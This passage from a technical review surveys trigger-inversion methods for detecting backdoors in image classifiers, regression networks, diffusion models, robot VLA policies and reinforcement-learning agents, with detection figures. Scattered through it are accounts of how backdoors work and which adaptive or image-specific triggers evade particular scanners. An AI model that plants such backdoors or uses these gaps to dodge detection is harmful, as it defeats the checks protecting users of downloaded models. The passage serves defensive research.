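The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works on all inputs, since the trigger is one of the changes that δₜ minimises over. The right-hand inequality rests on the assumption that the attacker has kept the trigger small.

The defender treats each label in turn as the possible target and searches for two things. One is a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel. The other is a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original. The altered image is

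x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the defender chooses m and Δ to minimise, over a set of clean images,

ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The loss ℓ is small when the network f assigns the altered images to the candidate label yₜ. The second term adds up the entries of the mask, which roughly counts the pixels that the trigger covers, and λ sets the weight of this term. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the network assigns more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate class with the trigger applied. Because the mask can take fractional values, gradient descent can shrink it gradually.

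The defender repeats the search for every label, which gives one mask size per label. A single size is hard to interpret because it depends on the image resolution and on how different the classes look, so the defender compares the sizes and looks for a label that an abnormally small mask can force.

Suppose a ten-class network gives mask sizes of 15, 82, 90, 95, 100, 100, 104, 108, 112 and 118. The median is 100. The distances from it are 85, 18, 10, 5, 0, 0, 4, 8, 12 and 18. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 9. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 13.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. A label's anomaly index is its mask's distance from the median divided by 13.3, so the mask of size 15 scores about 6.4. The method flags only labels with unusually small masks that score above 2, which excludes the next smallest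 mask, 82, with a score of 1.3.

Because the test uses the median, a single outlier has little effect on it. The small mask does, however, inflate the standard deviation of these ten sizes to about 29, so a test based on the mean would place that mask only 2.7 standard deviations below it.

### Detection results and cost

Wang, Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in four networks: one for recognising handwritten digits (10 labels), one for German traffic signs (43 labels), and two for faces from different collections (65 and 1,283 labels). The trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. They also tested two face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, each with 2,622 labels and a trigger covering 7% of the image. The attack success rate, as defined earlier for classifiers, exceeded 97% in all six networks. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored network and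 below 2 for every clean counterpart.

An index above 2 is weaker evidence when there are many labels. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 of 1,283, would cross the threshold by chance. In the backdoored network with 1,283 labels, the test flagged 23 clean labels along with the real target. Chance can't fully explain those 23, though, because no label crossed the threshold in the clean version of the same network.

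More labels also mean more searches. The network with 1,283 labels took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card, and a full scan of a network with 2,622 labels could take 17 days. Wang, Yao and colleagues noticed that the ranking of the labels settles after about ten rounds of optimisation. They ranked the labels at that point, finished the search only for the 100 most suspicious, and used another 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target label, though it also wrongly flagged nine others.

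The method assumes that the trigger is small in pixel space, that one fixed pattern works on most inputs, and that the attacker targets only one or a few classes. Later attacks have violated each of these assumptions.

### Large and blended triggers

A larger trigger needs a larger mask, which makes the target label harder to distinguish from the clean labels. In the traffic-sign network, Neural Cleanse detected white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, and missed larger ones. The limit depends on how large a mask is needed to make the network assign inputs to a clean label. It was 18% of the image for the digit network and 39% for the face network, which had 1,283 labels.

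Neural Cleanse does well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, even though such a trigger seems to violate the assumption that triggers are small. This kind of trigger is also harder for a person to see than an opaque square that big. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, trained 60 CIFAR-10 networks with a blended trigger, and Neural Cleanse flagged 59 of them. This is probably because the search looks for the smallest input change that activates the backdoor, which need not be the attacker's full trigger, and a small, opaque fragment of the pattern is enough.

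This won't hold for every pattern. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that triggers covering the full image are significantly harder to detect and repair. One remedy is to measure a trigger's size by how much it changes each pixel. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this to scan image classifiers that a third party has adapted from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. It searches for a trigger that may cover the whole image but can't change any pixel by more than a fixed amount. Otherwise, it works much like Neural Cleanse, with one search per class and a test for outliers. It needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images.

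### One backdoor, many triggers

The triggers that Neural Cleanse recovers often differ from the attacker's. For the digit classifier, the recovered mask had a size of 12 and was in the same corner as the real trigger, which had a size of 16. For the 65-person face network, the recovered mask had a size of 171, compared with 576 for the real trigger. In one of the networks with 2,622 labels, the recovered mask was about a tenth of the real trigger's size and in a different part of the image. All the recovered triggers still worked at least 97.5% of the time, and they activated many of the same neurons as the originals.

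*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) explains why this can happen. A backdoor occupies a region of the network's internal feature space, and any input change that moves an image into that region will produce the target label. The attacker's trigger is one such change. A defender can still identify the target class from a different trigger, but training the network to ignore that trigger may leave the attacker's trigger working.

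In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and ran trigger inversion repeatedly from random starting points. The recovered triggers varied widely, and many worked better than the original. With a checkerboard trigger, the same pattern with black and white swapped also activated the backdoor. They concluded that the defender should recover the whole distribution of working triggers.

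Standard image generators can't do this because they learn from examples, and the defender has no examples of triggers. Qiao and colleagues instead train a generator G that turns random noise z into a trigger, using the backdoored network to score the results. It minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · H

where F is the network's average confidence in the target class when the trigger is present, and H is an estimate of how varied the generated triggers are. The first term disappears once the confidence reaches a chosen level β, so there is no reward for finding the single strongest trigger. The second term then pushes the generator to cover as many different triggers as it can. Several generators with different values of β cover the stronger and weaker parts of the distribution.

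Qiao and colleagues tested 51 triggers, which represent all 512 black-and-white 3-by-3 pixel patterns if rotations, reflections and colour swaps count as the same. Generated triggers for the true target class worked more than 94.3% of the time on average, compared with less than 5.8% for the other classes, so the target was easy to identify. The researchers retrained each network to ignore the generated triggers, to check whether the generators had captured the original. The original's success rate fell from at least 92.3% to between 1.2% and 5.9%. Retraining against a single recovered trigger left that rate between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the pattern and on chance.

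However, the defender has to know the trigger's approximate size, and the experiments used only tiny patches, so the method offers little defence against large triggers. It also models variations around one backdoor, but an attacker may plant several distinct triggers for the same label. Inversion can struggle in that case, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a series of detector competitions. When Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine separate white-square triggers in the traffic-sign network, one run of Neural Cleanse found only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

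### Triggers that change with the image

Some triggers have no fixed pattern. They may be a slight warp of the whole image, a photographic filter, or a pattern that a second network computes separately for each image. No single mask and pattern can represent these triggers, and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 networks that Xu, Liu and colleagues trained with image-specific patterns.

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents FeatureRE, which looks for regularity in the network's internal features instead. However a trigger changes the pixels, it has to produce the same label on very different images. Wang, Mei and colleagues reasoned that some internal features must therefore take nearly the same values on every triggered image. This means the triggered images lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice of feature space on which those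 features are constant.

The defender splits the network after its last convolutional layer into a first part A, which turns an image into features, and a second part B, which turns features into a label. The search then has two unknowns. A small image-to-image network F stands for the trigger and can alter each image differently. A mask m selects the features that the trigger controls. If a = A(x) are the features of a clean image, and t is the average of the masked features over images that F has altered, the defender minimises

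L(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), yₜ)

The defender overwrites the selected features of clean images with their triggered values and checks whether the network outputs the candidate label. Three constraints keep the search from finding meaningless solutions. The transformation F may change the image only slightly, the selected features must vary little from one triggered image to the next, and the mask that selects them may cover only about 5% of the feature space. If the overwritten features produce the candidate label more than 80% of the time, the defender declares the network backdoored.

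With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE correctly classified an average of 93% of networks as clean or backdoored across six combinations of dataset and attack. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, K-arm, a pixel-space method, scored 100% for patches but 50% for photographic filters and 55% for image-specific triggers. Half of the networks were clean, so a detector that labelled every network clean would score 50%.

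FeatureRE did less well when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it, detecting 37 of 60 networks with image-specific triggers. Its detection accuracy also fell from 98% to 65% when Wang, Mei and colleagues simulated an adaptive attacker who controlled the training and knew the defence. That attack reduced the backdoored network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

### Several targets, or only some victims

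The outlier test works only if most labels are clean. In the traffic-sign network, it became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. The inversion still worked, and the backdoored labels still had smaller masks than the clean ones, but there were too many backdoored labels for them to count as outliers. In the extreme case, called an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts every class to the next one, so every label is a target.

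A source-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes. For example, a yellow square might make a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on warning signs. A search for a change that works on images from every class will miss this kind of backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching over every pair of source and target labels, which succeeded on one digit-recognition network. But at 14.6 seconds per search, scanning a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels would take about nine months. They also mention a divide-and-conquer search that would be far faster, but they did not evaluate it in detail.

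More recent methods avoid looping over the labels. BTI-DBF (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*) starts by using the defender's clean images to identify the normal features. It looks for a mask over the internal features such that the network classifies clean images correctly using only the features inside the mask, and wrongly using only the rest. It then treats the rest as candidates for the backdoor and trains a generator that changes them while leaving the normal features alone.

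Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the mask in this first step can grow until it includes every feature, which leaves none to examine. The original BTI-DBF detected only five of 20 networks with patch triggers and none of 20 with blended triggers. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised these figures to 18 and 20.

Their own method, BAN, combines this mask with a test of the weights. It multiplies each weight by a factor close to 1, choosing the factors to maximise the network's errors on clean images. In a backdoored network, these changes tend to activate the backdoor, so the errors collect in the target class instead of spreading over many classes as they do in a clean network. The result varies between attempts, so BAN also uses the mask to remove the normal features, which makes the backdoor's effect stronger. If the remaining features still send many images to one class, the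 defender treats the network as backdoored. This identifies the target class but not what the trigger looks like.

The table shows how many CIFAR-10 networks each of four methods flagged in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues. Each row covers 60 networks, 20 from each of three designs.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF with size penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
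| Small patch | 56 | 46 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Slight warp | 34 | 47 | 48 | 59 |
| Image-specific pattern | 0 | 37 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colour depth | 9 | 33 | 50 | 58 |

The two middle methods do worse than Neural Cleanse on the simplest triggers, patches and blended pictures. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards prominent features. A simple patch changes the network's internal features less than an elaborate trigger does, so a method tuned to large changes can miss it. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used could reasonably run Neural Cleanse alongside a newer method.

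BAN also withstood an attack that is both source-specific and image-specific, while Neural Cleanse detected none of the 20 networks with that backdoor. Neural Cleanse did flag 18 of 20 networks carrying one of the adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues. That attack's poisoned training examples had evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, but the shortcut evidently remains detectable in the trained network. Neither attack was designed to get around BAN's disturbance of the weights, so these tests don't show how BAN would fare against one that was.

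BAN is also faster. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. On a network with 200 classes, it took 19 minutes, while BTI-DBF took 97.

BTI-DBF and BAN still depend on labels, even though they don't loop over them. Both need the correct label of every clean image, and BAN looks for errors concentrated in one class. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE depend on the label list more directly, although researchers have adapted both to networks that output a number.

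### Triggers in clean models

Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, gives the example of a face collection in which one person always wears the same distinctive glasses. A network trained on this clean data may learn a natural backdoor that works just like a planted one, labelling anyone who wears the glasses as that person.

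*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The patch in a deliberately poisoned model was larger, covering 4.6%. In a film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of test reviews.

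Natural triggers seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues constructed triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks, and most still worked more than 70% of the time on networks with different designs. Not every kind of trigger occurs naturally, though. In 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, small patches succeeded 88% of the time on average, but slight warps succeeded only 32% of the time. A warp that works reliably should therefore be better evidence of tampering than a patch that does.

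A scanner's false alarm rate depends partly on its decision rule. Neural Cleanse compares labels with each other, so if a small patch can force each label, none stands out. This may be why it flagged none of the 60 clean networks in the table. FeatureRE flags any label whose trigger works more than 80% of the time, which natural triggers can do, and it flagged ten of the 60. But this fixed threshold can also catch a network in which every label is a target, which comparing labels would miss. FeatureRE correctly flagged nine of ten networks with all-to-all backdoors.

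Other methods try to tell natural triggers from planted ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes the victim class from the target class, and counts a trigger as planted only if it relies on different features. A patch that gets cats classified as dogs by adding something dog-like would count as natural. The check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from a scanner called ABS, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

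The same confusion affects language models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) recommends excluding words typical of the suspected class from the search, because they are likely to act as false triggers. It extends a technique from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) that changes only the loss function of an existing detector. *CSO-LLM* also describes the opposite error, in which a detector misses a planted trigger. When the poisoning rate is low, the trigger may work well but leave too weak a signal in the weights to be detected as an anomaly.

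Some defenders may not need to know where a trigger came from. Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, since anyone with a copy of the model can search for them. Rejecting the model wouldn't help much if its replacement has natural backdoors too. Tao and colleagues instead retrained a CIFAR-10 network against patches they generated during training. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replace half of the picture with half of an image from another class still worked every time after retraining.

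## Reverse-engineering a trigger when the output is a continuous value

The scans described so far choose their suspected targets from a classifier's list of labels. A robot policy has either no such list or one far too long to check in full.

### Too many targets to try

OpenVLA's binned actions are the closest equivalent to labels, but there are 256⁷ of them, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. Scanning them all with Neural Cleanse would take about 33 billion years at the 14.6 seconds per label it needed on a face-recognition network.

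The defender could instead test each bin of each number separately. That gives 7 × 256 = 1,792 targets, fewer than the 2,622 labels of the largest face-recognition networks in the Neural Cleanse tests. Such a scan might find a backdoor that opens the gripper, because that only requires setting one number to an extreme value. It would miss a backdoor that uses only ordinary values and causes harm through their combination or order, such as one that makes the robot carry a box to the wrong place.

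Neural Cleanse's outlier test would probably also work less well on bins. It relies on clean labels being about equally hard to force, but small movements are common in demonstrations and easy to provoke, while violent ones are rare. Neighbouring bins also stand for nearly the same movement, so a real trigger would tend to shrink the masks for several adjacent bins, not just one. Li and colleagues note that VLAs differ in how they turn actions into tokens, so the defender would have to redo the scan for each design.

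A model that outputs numbers directly has no bins, but a defender could divide the range of each output into bins. This is feasible for a network that outputs two angles, where ten bins per angle give 100 targets. It is not feasible for OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs 56 numbers at a time, because even two bins per number would give 2⁵⁶ targets.

### Letting the search find the target

The closest controlled test of inversion without labels comes from networks that estimate gaze direction (two angles) or head pose (three angles) from an image of a face. When backdoored, such a network outputs one fixed direction whenever the trigger is present. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecureGaze*, demonstrated this with a strip of white tape. Four people wore the tape on their faces while watching a square move around the corners of a screen, and the network estimated that all four were looking within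 two degrees of straight ahead.

A defender can avoid listing targets by making the target one of the unknowns. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, by a team in Delft and Pennsylvania, adapts Neural Cleanse in this way. As before, the defender optimises a mask m and a pattern Δ, but now also a target vector y, to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(y, f(xᵢ′)) + λ · |m|

where xᵢ′ is the i-th of N altered images and ℓ is the absolute error. The team adapted FeatureRE in the same way and compared both with a new method, DRMGuard, which has no explicit target. It trains a small image-to-image network G to produce altered images x′ = G(x) that minimise

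(λ₁/d) Σⱼ Var(fⱼ(x′)) + mean |x′ − x| + λ₂ · r

where fⱼ is the j-th of the network's d outputs. The variance term is small when all the altered images produce the same output, whatever they show. The middle term keeps the changes to the images small. The last term, r, measures a property of the network's inner features.

DRMGuard's variance term has much the same effect as the target vector in the adapted Neural Cleanse. The value that minimises the average squared error to a set of numbers is their mean, and that minimum error is their variance. Searching for the best target under squared error is therefore equivalent to minimising the variance, and using absolute error instead shouldn't make much difference. If DRMGuard works better, its other parts are probably the reason.

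### Why the whole feature layer matters

In a backdoored classifier, the argmax lets a few neurons decide the answer, and FeatureRE looks for those few. A regression network has no argmax. Each output is a weighted sum of the last layer's features h,

fⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖ ‖h‖ cos αⱼ + bⱼ

where wⱼ holds the weights, bⱼ is a constant, and αⱼ is the angle between h and wⱼ. (Some networks then apply one more function to the result.) If the trigger fixes only a few features, the others still change from image to image and move the output. A backdoor with a fixed target has to control their combined effect, so the team concludes that it involves all the neurons in the layer.

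The backdoor only has to fix the weighted sums of the features. In a network with 512 features and two outputs, the features could vary in 510 independent directions without changing either output. But a search that holds 5% of the features still and ignores the rest is unlikely to find a backdoor that fixes only these sums.

Since the weights are constant, a steady output suggests that the angles or the length of h, or both, have become steady. The team measured each by dividing its variance on triggered images by its variance on clean ones. The length was unreliable, and in one network it varied 2.6 times as much with the trigger as without it. This happened when the angles were close to 90 degrees, where the cosine is nearly zero and the length hardly affects the output. The angle ratio was at most 0.08 for all four attacks on both datasets examined, so DRMGuard uses it as r:

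r = (1/d) Σⱼ Var(αⱼ on altered images) / Var(αⱼ on clean images)

### A shortcut through the eyes

Even with this term, the search tends to find the wrong trigger. The team planted a backdoor triggered by a red square in the bottom-right corner, but the search altered the eyes instead. Once the eyes are unreadable, the network can't distinguish gaze directions and gives similar outputs for every face. Altering the eyes has the same effect on a clean network, so it isn't evidence of a backdoor.

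DRMGuard therefore limits changes to the pixels that matter most. It measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, rescales the result to a sensitivity T between 0 and 1, and feeds the network

x′ = G(x) · (1 − T) + x · T

At a pixel with a sensitivity of 0.9, only a tenth of the generator's change is applied, so the search must also cover other parts of the image. But this rule may also cause the search to miss a trigger placed over the eyes, such as a pair of glasses. The fixed patches in these tests were all in the corner.

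After the search, the defender compares the average change made to the images with a threshold of 3% of the total pixel value of the brightest clean image. If the change is below the threshold, the network is probably backdoored.

### Detection results

For each setting, the team trained ten clean and ten backdoored networks. Some attacks added a fixed patch and altered the labels, while others added the patch mostly to images whose correct direction was already near the attacker's target. The remaining attacks used triggers that a second network computed for each image, or slightly warped the image. Regression papers replace the attack success rate with an attack error, the average distance between the output on triggered images and the attacker's target. The attack error here was between 0.7 and 3.3 degrees, compared with a clean network's ordinary error of 2.4 degrees.

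The table gives the ROC-AUC on MPIIFaceGaze, a collection of 45,000 face photographs. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| Attack | Adapted Neural Cleanse | Adapted FeatureRE | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| Image-specific pattern | 0.300 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
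| Slight warp | 0.940 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.005 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| All four together | 0.379 | 0.599 | 1.000 |

The adapted Neural Cleanse did worse than guessing overall. Its score of 0.005 on the clean-label attack means nearly every backdoored network needed a larger change than the clean ones. A defender can't fix this by reversing the test, because it ranked the networks almost correctly for warps. The adapted FeatureRE failed to find any change that gave different images similar outputs, which supports the argument about the feature layer.

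Even when a detector's scores perfectly separate backdoored networks from clean ones, its accuracy depends on the chosen threshold. On MPIIFaceGaze, DRMGuard found all ten backdoored networks for every attack but also flagged one of the ten clean ones, an accuracy of 95%. Against warp triggers, its accuracy was 100% on Biwi Kinect, 85% on Pandora and 70% on ColumbiaGaze, where it missed two backdoored networks and flagged four clean ones. It also missed three of ten backdoored networks that used MobileNet, a smaller architecture. Putting two backdoors with different targets in the same network caused no extra errors.

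Removing either the angle term or the sensitivity weighting made the method useless, because it flagged all 20 networks. Even lowering the angle term's weight λ₂ from 800 to 600 raised the false alarms from one to five. These results fit the idea that DRMGuard's advantage doesn't come from the variance term alone. The method also needs a fair amount of trusted data. The defender had a tenth of the dataset, about 4,500 images, and halving that raised the false alarms from one to two.

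The variance idea can also work for classifiers. Without the angle term, it detected seven of ten CIFAR-10 networks with patch backdoors and flagged none of the ten clean ones. It did not need to loop over the labels.

### A larger test and a stronger attacker

*SecureGaze* comes from the same research group and uses essentially the same method. Du and colleagues tested it on 200 backdoored and 40 clean gaze networks, covering five attacks and two datasets. Its average accuracy was 92.5% on one dataset and 94.5% on the other. It missed one backdoored network and flagged five clean ones, a false alarm rate of one in eight. That rate matters more to a defender who expects most models to be clean.

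The threshold may be the hardest part to transfer. Du and colleagues derived the 3% figure from ten clean networks, using the average change those networks needed minus two standard deviations. For head pose, they used different weights and a 5% threshold. With those settings, SecureGaze made no errors on Pandora, where DRMGuard had missed three networks. Someone checking a downloaded robot policy won't usually have ten clean policies of the same design. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed threshold may fail against a large trigger.

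Both papers simulate an adaptive attacker who knows about the angle term and trains the backdoor to defeat it. The mild version in the DRMGuard paper left detection accuracy at 95% and raised the attack error from 1.5 to 5.7 degrees. The SecureGaze paper tested a stronger version, which reduced detection accuracy from 92.5% to 67.5%. If the clean networks still produced three false alarms, SecureGaze must have missed half of the 20 backdoored networks.

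Du and colleagues consider this stronger attack ineffective because its outputs were 10.8 degrees from the target on average. That is fair if the attacker needs one particular direction. But with the trigger present, the network's estimates were also 12.8 degrees from the correct direction, compared with 16.0 for the ordinary attack. An attacker who only wanted a driver-monitoring system to fail would have lost little by using the stronger attack, and several attacks on robots are meant only to cause failure.

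### Does a triggered policy give a constant output?

DRMGuard assumes that every triggered input produces the same output vector. No published test shows how well this assumption holds for robot policies, so the following is inferred from how policies behave under the known attacks.

A backdoor that freezes the robot in one pose fits the assumption. An and colleagues include such a target in their work on flow-matching VLAs, making the triggered policy always produce the same action chunk. A defender who could adapt DRMGuard to the model's size would have a reasonable chance of finding this backdoor.

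Searching for a trigger that reduces the variance of the output only partly suits DropVLA's open-gripper backdoor, which fixes one of the seven action numbers and leaves the other six free. If all seven normally vary by the same amount, the trigger reduces the average variance by at most a seventh. Measuring the gripper's variance alone doesn't help, because a gripper that stays closed throughout a carry already has none. It would be better to choose the target action first, then search for a small image change that opens the gripper in frames where the robot must hold on. This is the search Neural Cleanse runs for every class, limited to one target. A defender could repeat it for a few other dangerous single actions. However, a change that merely hides the held object might also make a clean policy let go, so the search could raise a false alarm.

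An and colleagues describe another target that defeats the variance term completely. The triggered policy takes the correct action plus a constant offset, so the robot consistently misses. Adding a constant c to every action leaves the spread unchanged:

Var(A + c) = Var(A)

The output then varies as much as a clean policy's, and only the difference between the triggered and clean outputs is constant. A defender could minimise the variance of f(x′) − f(x) instead. The search would also have to require a large average difference, because leaving the image unchanged would give zero variance.

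With longer behaviours, even the difference changes over time. One of the attacks in the AttackVLA benchmark makes a robot perform a predetermined sequence of actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Two triggered runs may match at the same stage, but within one run, reaching for the object doesn't match lifting it. A defender would have to compare frames from the same stage without knowing what the stages are.

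GoBA, which redirects the robot to a box, violates the assumption completely. If the box is to the left of the robot's hand in one scene and to the right in another, the triggered policy moves left in the first and right in the second, and the movements average out to staying still. The real trigger leaves the variance about as high as it was, so the search would favour some other change that stops the robot from moving. Hiding the soup might do this, much as hiding the eyes did for gaze. *TMT* adds that malicious and normal behaviour can consist of the same actions and differ in the goal those actions serve together. GoBA's trigger keeps the goal constant, but a defender can't read the goal from a single output.

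BadVLA and INFUSE only need the robot to fail, so their triggered actions may have nothing in common. Therefore, none of the four attacks used as test cases here fully meets DRMGuard's assumption.

### Models that generate from noise

Generative diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, also have continuous outputs, and researchers have developed trigger inversion methods for them. According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), detectors that rely on labelled data don't apply to these models. The inversion methods use the generation process instead.

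An ordinary diffusion model learns by watching images dissolve into noise step by step and learning to reverse each step. In the backdoored version, a little of the trigger δ enters at every step as well. *PureDiffusion* (2024) writes step t as

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + m(t) · δ + n(t) · ε

where ε is random noise and βₜ, m(t) and n(t) set the proportions. After the last step, the noise is centred on the trigger instead of on zero. To get back to the attacker's image, the network has to remove some of the trigger at every step, so its output contains a shift that depends on δ.

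*Elijah* (2023) introduced a search for this shift. It looks for a change τ to the starting noise that moves the network's output in proportion to τ, then generates a batch of images from the shifted noise and checks how smooth and similar they are. The right proportion is hard to know because it differs from the one used in training. *PureDiffusion* estimates it for each step, and *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) combines many steps in one loss.

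π0 also starts from noise, but these methods don't carry over directly. Its trigger is in the camera image that guides generation, and the starting noise is the same with or without it, so there is no trigger for the network to remove. Text-to-image models are a closer match, since a trigger in the prompt also guides generation from outside. For those, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) does without a search for the trigger. It learns how a model's internal state normally changes between steps on benign prompts and treats departures from that pattern as signs of a backdoor.

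A defender could still try DRMGuard's variance term on a flow-matching policy. The starting noise has to stay fixed, or it will add variance of its own. The search may not need to run all ten steps. In the first step, an ideally trained network outputs the average of the actions it has learned for that observation, minus the starting noise, so adding the noise back gives an estimate of the action from a single pass. This estimate should also suit the backdoors that An and colleagues study, which act on the early steps. No published work appears to have tested trigger inversion on a flow-matching or diffusion policy.

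Another option is to scan only the part of a VLA that processes images and text. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) inverts backdoors in encoders such as CLIP, which output a vector and have no list of labels. With text triggers, it found 91.7% of the backdoored CLIP models, and 87.3% of the models it flagged were backdoored. A scan took about six minutes. Recovering the backdoor's features was harder in SigLIP, an encoder that both OpenVLA and π0 use. Even if the encoder is clean, there may be a backdoor in the layers that turn features into actions.

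### What a search on a robot policy would face

*DropVLA*, which also appeared under the title *TabVLA* (2025), tested how far its trigger, a red dot, could change and still make the gripper open. An attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second. Changing the dot to a triangle, doubling its size or making it 80% transparent left the success rate at 99.5%, but moving it to the centre of the image cut the rate to 0.5%. These results suggest that a defender could search for such a trigger without matching its exact appearance, as long as the search covers the right part of the image.

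Recovering a physical trigger is harder, because an object's position in the image changes as the robot and its camera move. On a real arm, with a blue cube as the trigger, the attack worked in 20% of 200 trials. A mask over fixed pixels is a poor description of an object that moves around the image. DRMGuard's generator can alter each image differently, but it isn't constrained to make the changes look like one solid object seen from several angles. Searching over images cannot find the trigger in *State Backdoor* at all, because that trigger is the pose of the robot's own arm.

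The search also depends on the choice of clean images. In the simulated tests, the trigger appeared only after the robot had lifted an object, when opening the gripper would drop it. A search using images from the start of a task, when the gripper is open and empty, would find nothing.

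## Searching for triggers by running the policy in its environment

A defender who can run a policy in a simulator can look for triggers by acting on the policy's surroundings instead of optimising a single input. This approach suits backdoors whose trigger is a sequence of events and whose harm may appear many steps later.

### Triggers made of moves

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated such a backdoor in simulated two-player games. Each player controls a jointed body, either a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. In Run to Goal the players race past each other to opposite finish lines, in You Shall Not Pass one tries to block the other, and in Sumo each tries to make the other fall. The attacker can't edit the victim's observations but controls the opponent, whose movements the victim observes. In the main tests, the trigger was the opponent standing still for a while.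 In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 49.9% of games without the trigger and 17.0% with it.

The victim is a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, so it can keep playing badly after the opponent returns to normal play. The failing behaviour that the victim learned to imitate took 40 steps on average to lose at Sumo and 223 to lose the ant race.

Neural Cleanse and its successors optimise single inputs, so they are poorly suited to finding this trigger, which no single observation contains. The first wrong action may also be a slightly misplaced foot, which nobody would list as a target. To connect an opponent's move with a fall 50 steps later, a gradient would have to pass through the physics, the victim's memory and every action in between. An optimised observation might also show the opponent in a position that no real movement could produce. The defender can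 instead try out sequences of moves and watch the victim's reward.

### Training an opponent to set off the backdoor

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a second policy to play against the suspect one, which stays fixed. The defender needs to see the suspect policy's rewards but not its weights.

Each training game has two phases. For the first N steps (40 for ants, 10 for humanoids), the new opponent moves freely and receives the negative of the suspect's reward at every step. It then stands still for another 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards r:

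R = −(r_N + r_(N+1) + … + r_(N+50))

The wait is necessary because a triggered agent's reward looks normal at first and becomes clearly lower only after about 40 steps. The opponent succeeds in the ant race if R exceeds a threshold, and in the humanoid games if the suspect falls over. It gains 1,000 points for success and loses 1,000 for failure, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm gradually makes the successful moves more likely.

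To set the threshold, the defender runs the suspect 500 times against a motionless opponent and applies the same median statistic as Neural Cleanse:

T = median(R) + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD(R)

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. This corresponds to an anomaly index of 4, twice the cut-off in Neural Cleanse.

Whether a backdoor activates can depend on the players' starting positions, which the simulator's random seed determines. Guo, Li and colleagues therefore repeat the search with many seeds and declare the agent backdoored if any search succeeds.

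The tests covered 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each game. Some of the backdoors made the agent freeze or move at random. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of searches succeeded on backdoored ants and at least 36.6% on backdoored humanoids. No search succeeded on a clean agent, so the method classified every agent correctly.

Each search can have a low success rate because an agent is flagged if any search succeeds. If searches were independent and each had an 11.6% chance of finding a backdoor, 25 of them would find it about 95% of the time. But running more searches also increases false alarms. If one search in a thousand succeeded on a clean agent by accident, 500 independent searches would flag that agent 39% of the time.

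The method is also slow. Training for 2,500 iterations took about six hours, although the first trigger usually turned up within 1,000.

### Searching a tree of moves

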